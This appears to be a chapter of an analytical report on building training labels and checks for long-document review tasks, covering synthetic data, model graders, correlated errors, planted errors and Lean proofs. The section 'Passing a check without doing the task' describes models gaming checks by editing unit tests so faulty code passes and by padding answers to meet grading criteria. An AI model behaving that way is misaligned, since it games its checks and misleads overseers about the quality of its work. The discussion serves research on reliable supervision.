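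It is unclear whether this would help with very long documents. A strong model can probably recognise a contradiction when it sees the two passages together, and imperfect labels may be enough to elicit that ability. But pretraining data contains hardly any complete lists of the faults in a 1,000-page document, so the model may have little ability to search exhaustively in the first place. Misra and colleagues' eight false sums worked because the model could learn the missing skill from rewards, which are not available here.

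Incomplete labels are a problem even if the hypothesis is right. How many problems to list and when to stop looking are part of an answer's format, so a model that learns only format could still learn to stop too early, perhaps from a few hundred examples.

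## Can language models write the labels instead?

Language models are cheap, and fatigue doesn't affect their work on long documents. In 2026, GPT-5.5 could review a psychology paper for about 30 cents, while an expert paid $100 an hour would cost about $67 just to read a 10,000-word paper. So a developer whose human annotators overlook most of a document's problems will naturally try using models to write the demonstrations or grade answers.

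### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write nearly all the data for its own instruction fine-tuning. GPT-3 was then fresh from pretraining. The procedure works as follows:

1. The researchers write a seed pool of 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. The model sees eight instructions from the pool, normally six by people and two from its own earlier rounds, and writes new ones.
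3. The model writes an input and an answer for each new instruction. If the task is to sort things into categories, it picks the answer first and then writes an input to match.
4. A filter removes instructions that are too similar to existing ones or that mention things like images, and examples that are duplicates or have obvious faults. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

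Wang and colleagues reversed the order for sorting tasks because the model's inputs were lopsided. Asked for a sentence to check for grammatical errors, it usually wrote a correct one. A model asked to write contracts and then list their inconsistencies might well produce mostly consistent contracts. (Choosing the answer first is also the basic idea behind planted errors.)

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. The filter does not test whether an answer is true, so one of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the answer was acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in 54%.

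Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a test of 119 unfamiliar tasks, scored by word overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 had mostly written irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so it could learn even from a wrong answer in the right format. However, the training answers averaged 19 words, and a long review has far more room for errors and omissions.

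When Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, the trained model did 10% better. Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *LongForm*, cite the 54% figure as a reason to avoid model-written answers altogether. They took 15,000 passages from Wikipedia and other websites and had a model write only an instruction that each passage could answer. This works well for essays and explanations, but it is much less useful for exhaustive reviews of long contracts, because hardly any such reviews exist for the model to write instructions for.

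### Learning from a stronger model

The rewritten answers helped because they came from a better model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the limits of this approach by fine-tuning smaller models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did little or no better than before the fine-tuning, and more imitation data sometimes made them do worse.

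One question was about how two machine learning methods differ. ChatGPT and the model trained to imitate it both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitator's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily have missed this difference in accuracy.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. After training on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs about facts found on Wikipedia, the models quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would require either a better base model or a much larger and more varied set of imitation data.

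Within weeks, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) tried the second option in *Orca*. They collected 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from the stronger GPT-4, using prompts that asked for explanations and step-by-step reasoning. The 13-billion-parameter model they trained on these answers matched ChatGPT on hard reasoning tasks and came within about four points of it on professional and academic exams, but remained behind GPT-4. Vicuna, an earlier imitator of the same size, had reached only 48% of ChatGPT's score on the reasoning tasks, although GPT-4 had graded its general quality at 92% of ChatGPT's. The 2023 warning was therefore right about small sets of short answers but too pessimistic about imitation in general. According to Lambert's textbook, stronger models now write most demonstrations.

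A teacher model can only help where it is better than the student. A model trained on its own answers, for example, learns to reproduce the mix of answers it already gives. Self-Instruct avoided this because worked examples in the prompt showed GPT-3 what an answer should look like. Training then taught it to answer that way without the examples.

The strongest model has no better model to learn from. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, because checking even one conversation thoroughly could take extensive research, and people often needed AI help to do it. They acknowledge that this may have worked partly because Claude Opus 4.6 was much more capable than the models it was labelling. A developer labelling the output of its newest model does not have that advantage.

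### How many planted errors models find

On long texts, models may be better annotators than people even without a stronger teacher. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through models from three companies and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Some of the results were:

| System | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
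| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The BMJ's reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in their papers. The errors and subjects differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best model's lead is large. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026 and notes that developers have upgraded their models since.

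Together, the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. One deletion removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had measured anything they did not report, but none of the systems flagged this. Finding missing points is part of the standard example of a task beyond experts, and models seem to be weakest at that part.

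Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors, so most of its comments were about something else. Those comments may have been about real flaws in the original papers or about problems that did not exist. Litvak also used a model to match comments to planted errors and only spot-checked the results.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar result in eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of planted errors. It caught 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. Six models combined caught 83.3% of all planted errors. These figures may be too high because a model also wrote the errors, and models may be better at noticing the kinds of errors that models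 write.

OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and checks each passage against its neighbours and a running summary of definitions and claims. GPT-5.5 caught only 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt per paper. The slower procedure therefore made the same model a better annotator, which partly makes up for the lack of a stronger teacher. A developer could train GPT-5.5 to produce the longer list without the slower procedure, but the model would also learn to repeat the false alarms. Neither study used book-length documents, where a running summary would have to leave out much more.

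Nguyen and colleagues compared human and model reviews of 70 machine learning papers and found that the two groups noticed quite different things. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both groups, another 9 only from human reviewers, and another 15 only from models. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other concerns with the paper as a whole. The models concentrated on technical details and unsupported claims. The low overlap doesn't show who was right, and human reviewers rarely try to list everything.

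Feedback from a public version of OpenAIReview suggests that false alarms are a problem. Users disliked 283 comments, and Nguyen and colleagues attributed 109 of those dislikes to false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so the votes don't give a reliable estimate of precision.

### Subtle judgements

The July 2026 study *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* compared students and models on a task closer to detecting subtle bias. After a semester of training, twenty-four linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks. They decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. A senior researcher's labels served as the reference. The table gives average agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

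| Label | Students with each other | Students with researcher | Qwen with researcher | Llama with researcher | Mistral with researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Feeling | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement of people | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Assessment of things | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

All three models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on the three finer categories. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students because their figures measure agreement among three people, including the researcher, so any disagreement between two students lowers them. Each model's figures compare only the model and the researcher. Neither the students nor the senior researcher were native English speakers.

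The models shared a bias and often mislabelled judgements of people and assessments of things as expressions of feeling. A developer who compared their labels would therefore have found that the models agreed on many mistakes.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company. It was also larger for more accurate models, even after allowing for company and, where known, design.

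One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and sometimes on each other's outputs. Better models also make fewer careless mistakes, so more of their remaining errors may come from questions with a tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions, where the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

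A panel of models is therefore worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is much like comparing two passages of a contract. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

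Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the models had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the items that every model got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction". If models reviewing a contract also tend to report contradictions that aren't there, asking a second model to check a reported contradiction may not do much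 to catch false alarms.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found shared errors on true-or-false claims too. They give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

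Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found this average correlation within a model family, using one method of reading the models' internal activations. Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would lower the shared errors to 2.0%, so a second model's accuracy usually matters more than who made it.

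In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues could detect some of these errors without knowing the answers, by looking for contradictions. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", one of its answers must be wrong, and if two models do this, they must share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so this check misses the errors.

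The way researchers measure agreement can also make models look more reliable than they are. Potts and Sudhof first had two models judge conversations from the transcripts, and the models agreed with a kappa of 0.62. Kappa rose to 0.84 when both models instead worked from the same summary of tags that they and a third model had assigned. Two annotators using the same summary will tend to agree whether or not the summary is right.

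These findings are compatible with Litvak's, where combining systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, whereas a majority vote throws out most answers that only one model gives. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

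For a list of contradictions, it therefore makes sense to keep everything that any model reports and then check each entry, as with human readers. But the systems in Litvak's test were far from independent. All eleven systems and settings on Litvak's leaderboard missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected number missed by all eleven would have been about 0.02.

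### Graders that favour answers like their own

Models also grade answers that developers might use for training, and they tend to prefer their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other models ranked them. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written an answer made little difference.

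Researchers disagree about why graders prefer their own text. According to the review in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), some evidence suggests that graders favour text they find easy to predict, which includes text like their own. Other evidence links the preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. A stronger model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so some of the preference isn't bias. One 2026 study attributes about 90% of the measured preference to graders' uncertainty on difficult questions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to separate bias from quality by using other models as a reference, and found that writing style and the grader's later training data both affected the preference.

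A grader can also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research in which models preferred answers from models in their own family, even when grading against a rubric. If a developer uses such a grader to select training data, the student will learn the family's habits along with the qualities that made the answers good.

### Grading problems that the grader cannot solve

Shared errors matter most when the grader can't solve the problem itself. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case in which one model's answers served as the key for grading the others. This model graded every response correctly when its own answer was right, but when its answer was wrong, it rejected every correct response and accepted every response that repeated its mistake. Because wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, it would have accepted about 60% of the wrong responses to such questions.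 The graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

A model that reads a full solution can sometimes do better, because a good argument may reveal the model's mistake. The evidence from difficult subjects is mixed. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single general grader agreed poorly with people on whether proofs were sound. Separate graders for the final answer and for four kinds of faulty reasoning did much better, with an F1 score of 0.93. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models' grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from human grades. The models taking the exam scored below 40% on legal reasoning, so the graders were probably judging arguments they could not have written.

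Graders are much more reliable when they have the correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to legal questions against official answers and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It was stricter than the raters, and about 98.6% of the answers it accepted were correct, so a developer could safely train on those. Source documents also help. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three graders' F1 scores for finding errors rose from about 0.2 without the source to between 0.34 and 0.48 with it, but they still missed many errors or reported ones that weren't there.

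The question a developer asks the grader can matter as much as the material the grader is given. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of why requests had failed, where each request had failed for several reasons at once. Three graders were asked whether the stated reasons were true, and they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. Those marks barely predicted whether following the explanation would get the request approved. When asked directly whether it would, two of the graders answered very accurately, and the third did much worse. An explanation can state a true reason and leave out another, so a developer checking for completeness should ask about it explicitly.

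Models may be particularly lenient with their own work. *Coding Triangle* (2025) had models judge test cases for computer programs. When they judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones.

A developer could have experts check a sample of the model's grades and correct for its bias. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the grader is no more capable than the model it is grading, no such correction can reduce the number of expert-checked answers needed by more than half. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 expert-checked answers to measure a model's accuracy still needs at least 500, and those are hard to get on a task beyond experts.

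## Can labels be built without anyone solving the task?

Developers can sometimes label a problem without asking an expert to solve it by choosing the answer first and building the problem from it. For example, multiplying the primes 1,009 and 1,013 to get 1,022,117 takes a few seconds. Finding the two factors of 1,022,117 by hand takes much longer, but whoever did the multiplication already knows them, so the label is correct by construction.

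A developer can hide an answer in a long document in the same way. A developer who puts a contradiction into a contract knows which two pages conflict, while a reader has to search for them.

### Questions about one part of a long text

The first widely used recipes for long documents relied on a simpler difference, with the annotator reading less text than the model being trained. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, took long documents from their pretraining data and picked a random chunk of each. Meta's Llama 2 Chat wrote questions and answers about the chunk and then checked its own answers. The training example paired each question with the whole document, cut only where it exceeded the model's length limit, so the trained model had to find the chunk in a much longer text.

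The largest resulting model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-16k on seven of ten long-document tasks, although no person had labelled a long document for it. Its average lead was small (37.7 against 36.7). Xiong and colleagues note that it was particularly good at question answering, the format of the synthetic data.

Meta used a similar recipe for Llama 3 in 2024 because it had found human labelling of long inputs largely impractical, and fine-tuning on short examples alone had made the model significantly worse at long inputs. An earlier version of Llama 3 wrote questions about chunks of 8,000 tokens, and the training examples again included the whole document. For summaries, the model summarised each chunk and then summarised the summaries. For code, the team removed a file that at least five others depended on, and trained the model to name those files and write the missing code. The list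 of dependent files is correct because it comes from the import statements in the code. Synthetic long examples made up only 0.1% of the final mix, the share that gave the best results across short and long tests.

An answer that is true of a chunk can be false of the document. Suppose page 40 of a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and an amendment on page 310 changes it to 60. A model that sees only page 40 will write "30 days" as the label. Summarising chunk by chunk has a similar weakness, since a contradiction between two chunks is lost unless the summaries include both statements. These recipes teach a model to find a passage but do little to teach it to compare passages that are far apart.

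### Writing the document around the answer

Writing good questions about a whole long text requires a model that already understands long texts, which is the ability the developer is trying to teach. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing From Short to Long*, avoided this problem by taking question-and-answer pairs from human-labelled datasets and generating documents to fit them. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 2,000 words of background containing the evidence for the answer along with distracting detail. They then joined ten of these backgrounds to make the input longer.

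Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data plus 1,600 of these examples, averaged 38.57 on LongBench, a set of long-document tests. It averaged 25.39 when trained instead with 1,600 examples whose questions and answers a model had written from existing long texts, and 23.35 with no long examples.

Part of this lead may come from the answers rather than the documents. The human-written pairs came from the training sets of the same eight tasks that Zhu and colleagues tested, and LongBench scores these tasks by word overlap with reference answers, so a model could gain by learning how those datasets phrase answers. But the documents also helped, since the model did worse when Zhu and colleagues trained it on the same pairs without their invented backgrounds. For the questions that a model had written from long texts, including the text brought no further improvement, so the model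 had learned little about reading from those examples. Zhu and colleagues' method also raised accuracy on an unfamiliar reading test from 71.4% to 76.2%. Human-labelled data remained better for questions that draw on several documents.

Invented documents tend to be logically simple and much alike. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Learn from Context* that models trained on such documents improve little. In September 2026 they described an alternative that starts from real public documents, such as court opinions, company filings and technical standards. A model altered each one by changing names and numbers, renumbering sections and reordering lists.

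Wu and colleagues altered the documents to stop the annotating model from answering from memory. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored almost zero once names in the standard were changed. For each altered document, a model wrote up to three questions, each with at least seven grading criteria. A larger model, the teacher, answered every question twice, once with the document and once without. Wu and colleagues kept a question only if the teacher's answer met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed at first and were sent back for rewriting.

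This produced 9,625 examples from 3,515 documents. Training on them raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-bench, a test of long-document tasks in which an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. Reinforcement learning, with the share of criteria met as the reward, raised the score to 24.6%, slightly above the teacher's 23.9%. Fine-tuning helped more on tasks with mostly fictional documents, where accuracy rose from 17.5% to 31.1%, than on tasks with public documents, where it rose from 9.0% to 12.2%. This suggests the model learned to work from a text rather than recall particular documents.

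However, the labels in this dataset are not correct by construction. Altering the document makes an answer likely to depend on the text, but the teacher may still misread it. An answer could enter the training set even if it failed four of its ten criteria, and a model also wrote the criteria.

### How to plant an error

Planted errors come closer to guaranteed labels because the person or model that makes the change can record it. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automatically planted errors in 623 papers from a machine learning conference. They built the collection to test models, but a developer could train on the same kind of data, using the altered paper as the input and a description of the error as the label.

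A model first lists a paper's main claims. For each claim, it changes one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, and records the old text, the new text and an explanation. A fresh copy of the model then removes changes that openly announce an error, changes that only point out a limitation the paper already had, and errors that look too easy. Another fresh copy searches the altered paper for the error, with a prompt saying that a claim has been broken. Xi and colleagues discarded every error that this copy found.

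| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the model | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing invalid ones | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing ones that looked too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After removing ones that did not match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing ones that a fresh copy found | 1,560 | 632 |
| In papers that still compiled | 1,287 | 468 |

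The fresh copy of GPT-5 missed 632 of the 1,358 errors it searched for, or 47%, although GPT-5 had written all of them. GPT-5 could therefore label errors that it would not have found by reading the paper, which is the main advantage of planting errors when a task is beyond existing annotators. The 47% is probably somewhat too high, because a search counted as a success only if the model quoted roughly the right words. The final test used a looser rule, and GPT-5 found 31% of its own surviving errors.

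Human checkers judged 57 of 59 errors that GPT-5 inserted to be valid (97%), and 53 of 59 that Gemini inserted (90%). The invalid ones only restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out an existing limitation. On these small samples, between 3% and 10% of the labels would teach a model to report an error where there is none. By comparison, only 54% of Self-Instruct's examples were fully valid. But the checkers started with the altered passage and its explanation, so they were judging a proposed error rather than searching for one.

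### An inserted contradiction and an inserted slant

Suppose clause 4 on page 12 of a contract gives the supplier 30 days to deliver an order. Page 480 reads, "The 30-day delivery period in clause 4 begins when the supplier confirms the order." The developer changes "30-day" to "20-day" on page 480 and writes this label: "Page 12 gives the supplier 30 days to deliver, but page 480 describes the same period as 20 days."

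Anyone can confirm the label by opening the two pages, regardless of their opinion of the supplier. The developer still has to look for other mentions of the delivery period. If page 200 also says 30 days, it conflicts with page 480 too, and a complete label should list it. To address this, Xi and colleagues had a model find every passage affected by a change, including passages whose own text had not changed.

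Suppose a report says, "The company closed the factory in March after three years of losses." The developer changes "closed" to "abandoned" and labels the new word as biased against the company. The developer can be certain that the word changed and why, but not that the new sentence is biased. If the company left without paying its workers, "abandoned" may be a fair description, and a reader who knows this could reject the label.

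Nobody has established that the original sentence was neutral. It includes the company's reason for closing the factory but nothing about the workers, so a trade union official might find the altered version more balanced. A slant has to be judged against a neutral version, unlike a contradiction, which requires only two statements that cannot both be true.

A label that compares the two sentences would be safer. Most readers would probably agree that the altered sentence is more hostile to the company than the original, even if they disagree about which is fairer. A developer could use many such pairs to train a model to detect the direction of a slant, but would still have to decide how much slant is worth reporting.

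Deleting something raises a similar problem. If the developer removes a sentence saying that all 200 workers received offers of other jobs, the developer knows exactly what is missing, but not whether a fair report had to include it. If the altered text contains no other trace of the offers, no reader could know about them, and the label would teach the model to guess. Deletions make better labels when the rest of the document shows that something is missing, such as when the methods section lists four measurements and the results give only three.

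### Automatic checks

For some tasks a program can judge an answer that nobody has written in advance. The simplest check compares a final answer with a known one. For mathematics problems, the Llama 3 team had the model write several solutions and used those that reached the right result as demonstrations, so nobody had to write out the steps. Somebody still had to work out the result, unless they had built the problem from it, as with the two primes.

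Running a program against tests requires less knowledge, because a test can specify what the program should do without showing how. The Llama 3 team found that training their largest model on its own programs did not help and could make it worse. They then checked the programs for errors, ran them against tests, and had the model revise the ones that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. The model could learn from its own work without a stronger teacher because running the code provided information missing from its first answer.

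Formal proof extends this to questions that no expert has answered. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check each step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

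Nobody could have written demonstrations for the unsolved problems among these. But a developer can have a model attempt such a problem thousands of times, keep any proof that Lean accepts and train on it. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step in a complete Lean proof.

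Formal proof does not remove people entirely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges that the company's staff helped put the proofs from an earlier release into Lean. But this was a much smaller task than finding the proofs, and models now write much of the Lean code.

### Why harder tasks need stricter checks

The harder the task, the more damage a slightly faulty check does. Suppose a share s of a model's attempts are right, and the check accepts all of those plus a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

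s / (s + (1 − s)f)

If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers, the results are as follows:

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A check that works well for school mathematics could therefore fill a training set with wrong answers to research problems. For 91% of the accepted answers in the last row to be right, the check could accept only one in every 10,000 wrong answers. Lean is strict enough for this, though in 2026 its developers had to fix a bug in the core program that checks proofs.

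The more common danger is that Lean correctly checks the wrong statement. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c and powers n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. No proof of it would pass, so a model could waste many attempts on it but could not earn an undeserved reward.

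A misstated theorem does more harm when the error makes it too easy to prove. If someone mistakenly writes a theorem about every whole number above 2 and below 3, any conclusion is provable because no such numbers exist. A model that earns a reward for accepted proofs would earn one here without doing any of the intended mathematics.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Xena sees no reason to think the other theorems would fail a careful comparison, but in many cases nobody had yet made one.

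Making that comparison can be a large task. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Lean can check the proof, but experts still have to confirm that it proves what they meant. The statement alone rests on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

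A developer could apply the same idea to parts of a contract. If someone translates the dates, amounts and percentages into formulas, a program can look for contradictions, such as three partners who each receive 40% of the profits. But a clause requiring "reasonable efforts" has no obvious formula, and a mistake in translation could create a contradiction or hide one.

### Passing a check without doing the task

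Models can also learn to satisfy a check in ways its designers did not intend. When a program failed its tests in the Llama 3 procedure, the model could fix the program or change the tests. Changing the tests is right if they were wrong, but it can also let a faulty program pass. Passing unit tests is therefore much weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model that wrote it can also change the tests.

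Grading criteria are even easier to satisfy with extra text. After reinforcement learning, the median answer from Wu and colleagues' model grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens, and the model failed criteria against made-up content about 2% more often. Wu and colleagues think the model was writing more to meet more criteria. When they penalised long reasoning, accuracy fell to 20.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning, so the penalty also removed useful reasoning.

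Planted errors allow a similar shortcut, because a model that flags every sentence will find every planted error. FLAWS therefore lets a model report at most ten excerpts per paper and limits their length. For training, a developer would need a comparable limit or a penalty for false reports, but applying a penalty requires knowing which reports are false.

### Errors that nobody planted or marked

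The original document usually has problems of its own. The heart failure report discussed earlier contained at least 39 discrepancies when it was published. If a developer had planted one more and listed only that one in the label, fine-tuning on the label would have taught a model to overlook the others. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly to reduce this risk, but peer review misses many problems.

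A developer can work around this problem by running the model on both versions of the document. The developer rewards the model for reporting the planted error in the altered version and penalises it for reporting the same error in the original. Anything the model reports in both versions earns neither a reward nor a penalty, because it could be a real problem that nobody has marked. This method uses only the part of the label that is certain, but it leaves many false alarms unpenalised, so somebody still has to check a sample of these reports.

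Altering real documents can introduce contradictions that no label records. For example, a model may change a sales figure in a table but not the total below it. Such contradictions do little harm when the question is about something else, as in most of Wu and colleagues' examples, but they would be a serious flaw in data for teaching a model to find inconsistencies.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A document's authors, and often several reviewers, have already missed the natural errors that remain in the finished version, while usually only a model has missed a planted error. Every FLAWS error breaks a main claim, but real papers also contain wrong units, miscopied numbers and doubtful assumptions that affect no particular claim. The choice of model also matters. GPT-5's surviving errors were harder to find than Gemini's, perhaps because GPT-5 had filtered out more of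 the easy ones.

A trained model might learn to recognise signs of the edit instead of the error itself. If a model wrote the altered sentence and a person wrote the rest of the paper, a slight change of style could reveal the edit. Human checkers saw no such inconsistencies in the FLAWS papers they examined, but a model that trains on thousands of examples may pick up cues that people miss. Style would be a less useful clue if the model that inserted the error also reworded other passages without changing their meaning. Some training documents should also have no planted error, or the trained model may learn that there is always exactly one to find.

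Little direct evidence shows how well training on planted errors carries over to natural ones. In related work that Wu and colleagues cite, models fine-tuned on synthetic long texts consistently did worse than models fine-tuned on real documents. A developer could test for the same gap with errors that researchers have found in published papers, but these are scarce. Retraction notices often leave out exactly what was wrong, and one team that located errors by hand collected only 91, in 83 papers. That is too few for most training but enough to usefully test a model trained on planted errors.

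Bias and importance are harder to label because no program can check them. FLAWS partly accounts for importance by aiming each error at a main claim, but this doesn't teach a model to rank 20 naturally occurring problems in a report. A program can confirm that a review mentions the word "abandoned", but a person still has to judge whether the objection is fair and whether it belongs near the top of the list.

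## How far can people supervise such tasks with help from models?

A model can help people judge more of a long document by condensing the text, pointing to suspicious passages, arguing for and against an answer, or grading answers by criteria that experts have written. People then have much less to read, but they rely on the model to include everything important.

### Splitting a book into parts

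In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. They cut each book into short chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, annotators wrote summaries for the model to imitate or chose the better of two. The annotators judged a summary only against the text it was made from, either a passage of the novel or a string of lower-level summaries. Having someone read the whole book for every label would have cost over 50 times as much.

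To test the summaries, pairs of annotators read 40 popular new books in full and rated each summary from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, but on average its summaries were clearly worse than human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from individual steps, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into parts, but splitting it would still save annotators many hours.

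Splitting fails when the meaning of one part depends on another. Wu and colleagues cite a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. An annotator who saw only that passage would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also mention resentment that builds up through small hints, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Bias in a report can build up the same way.

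Annotators miss contradictions between distant chapters for a similar reason. Suppose a developer splits a document with 2,000 claims into 20 parts of 100 claims each. Each part contains 4,950 pairs of claims, so the 20 parts cover 99,000 of the 1,999,000 possible pairs, or about 5%. Annotators who judge the parts separately never compare the other 95%. If page 12 allows 30 days for delivery and page 480 allows 20, the summary of each part can be accurate without revealing the contradiction.

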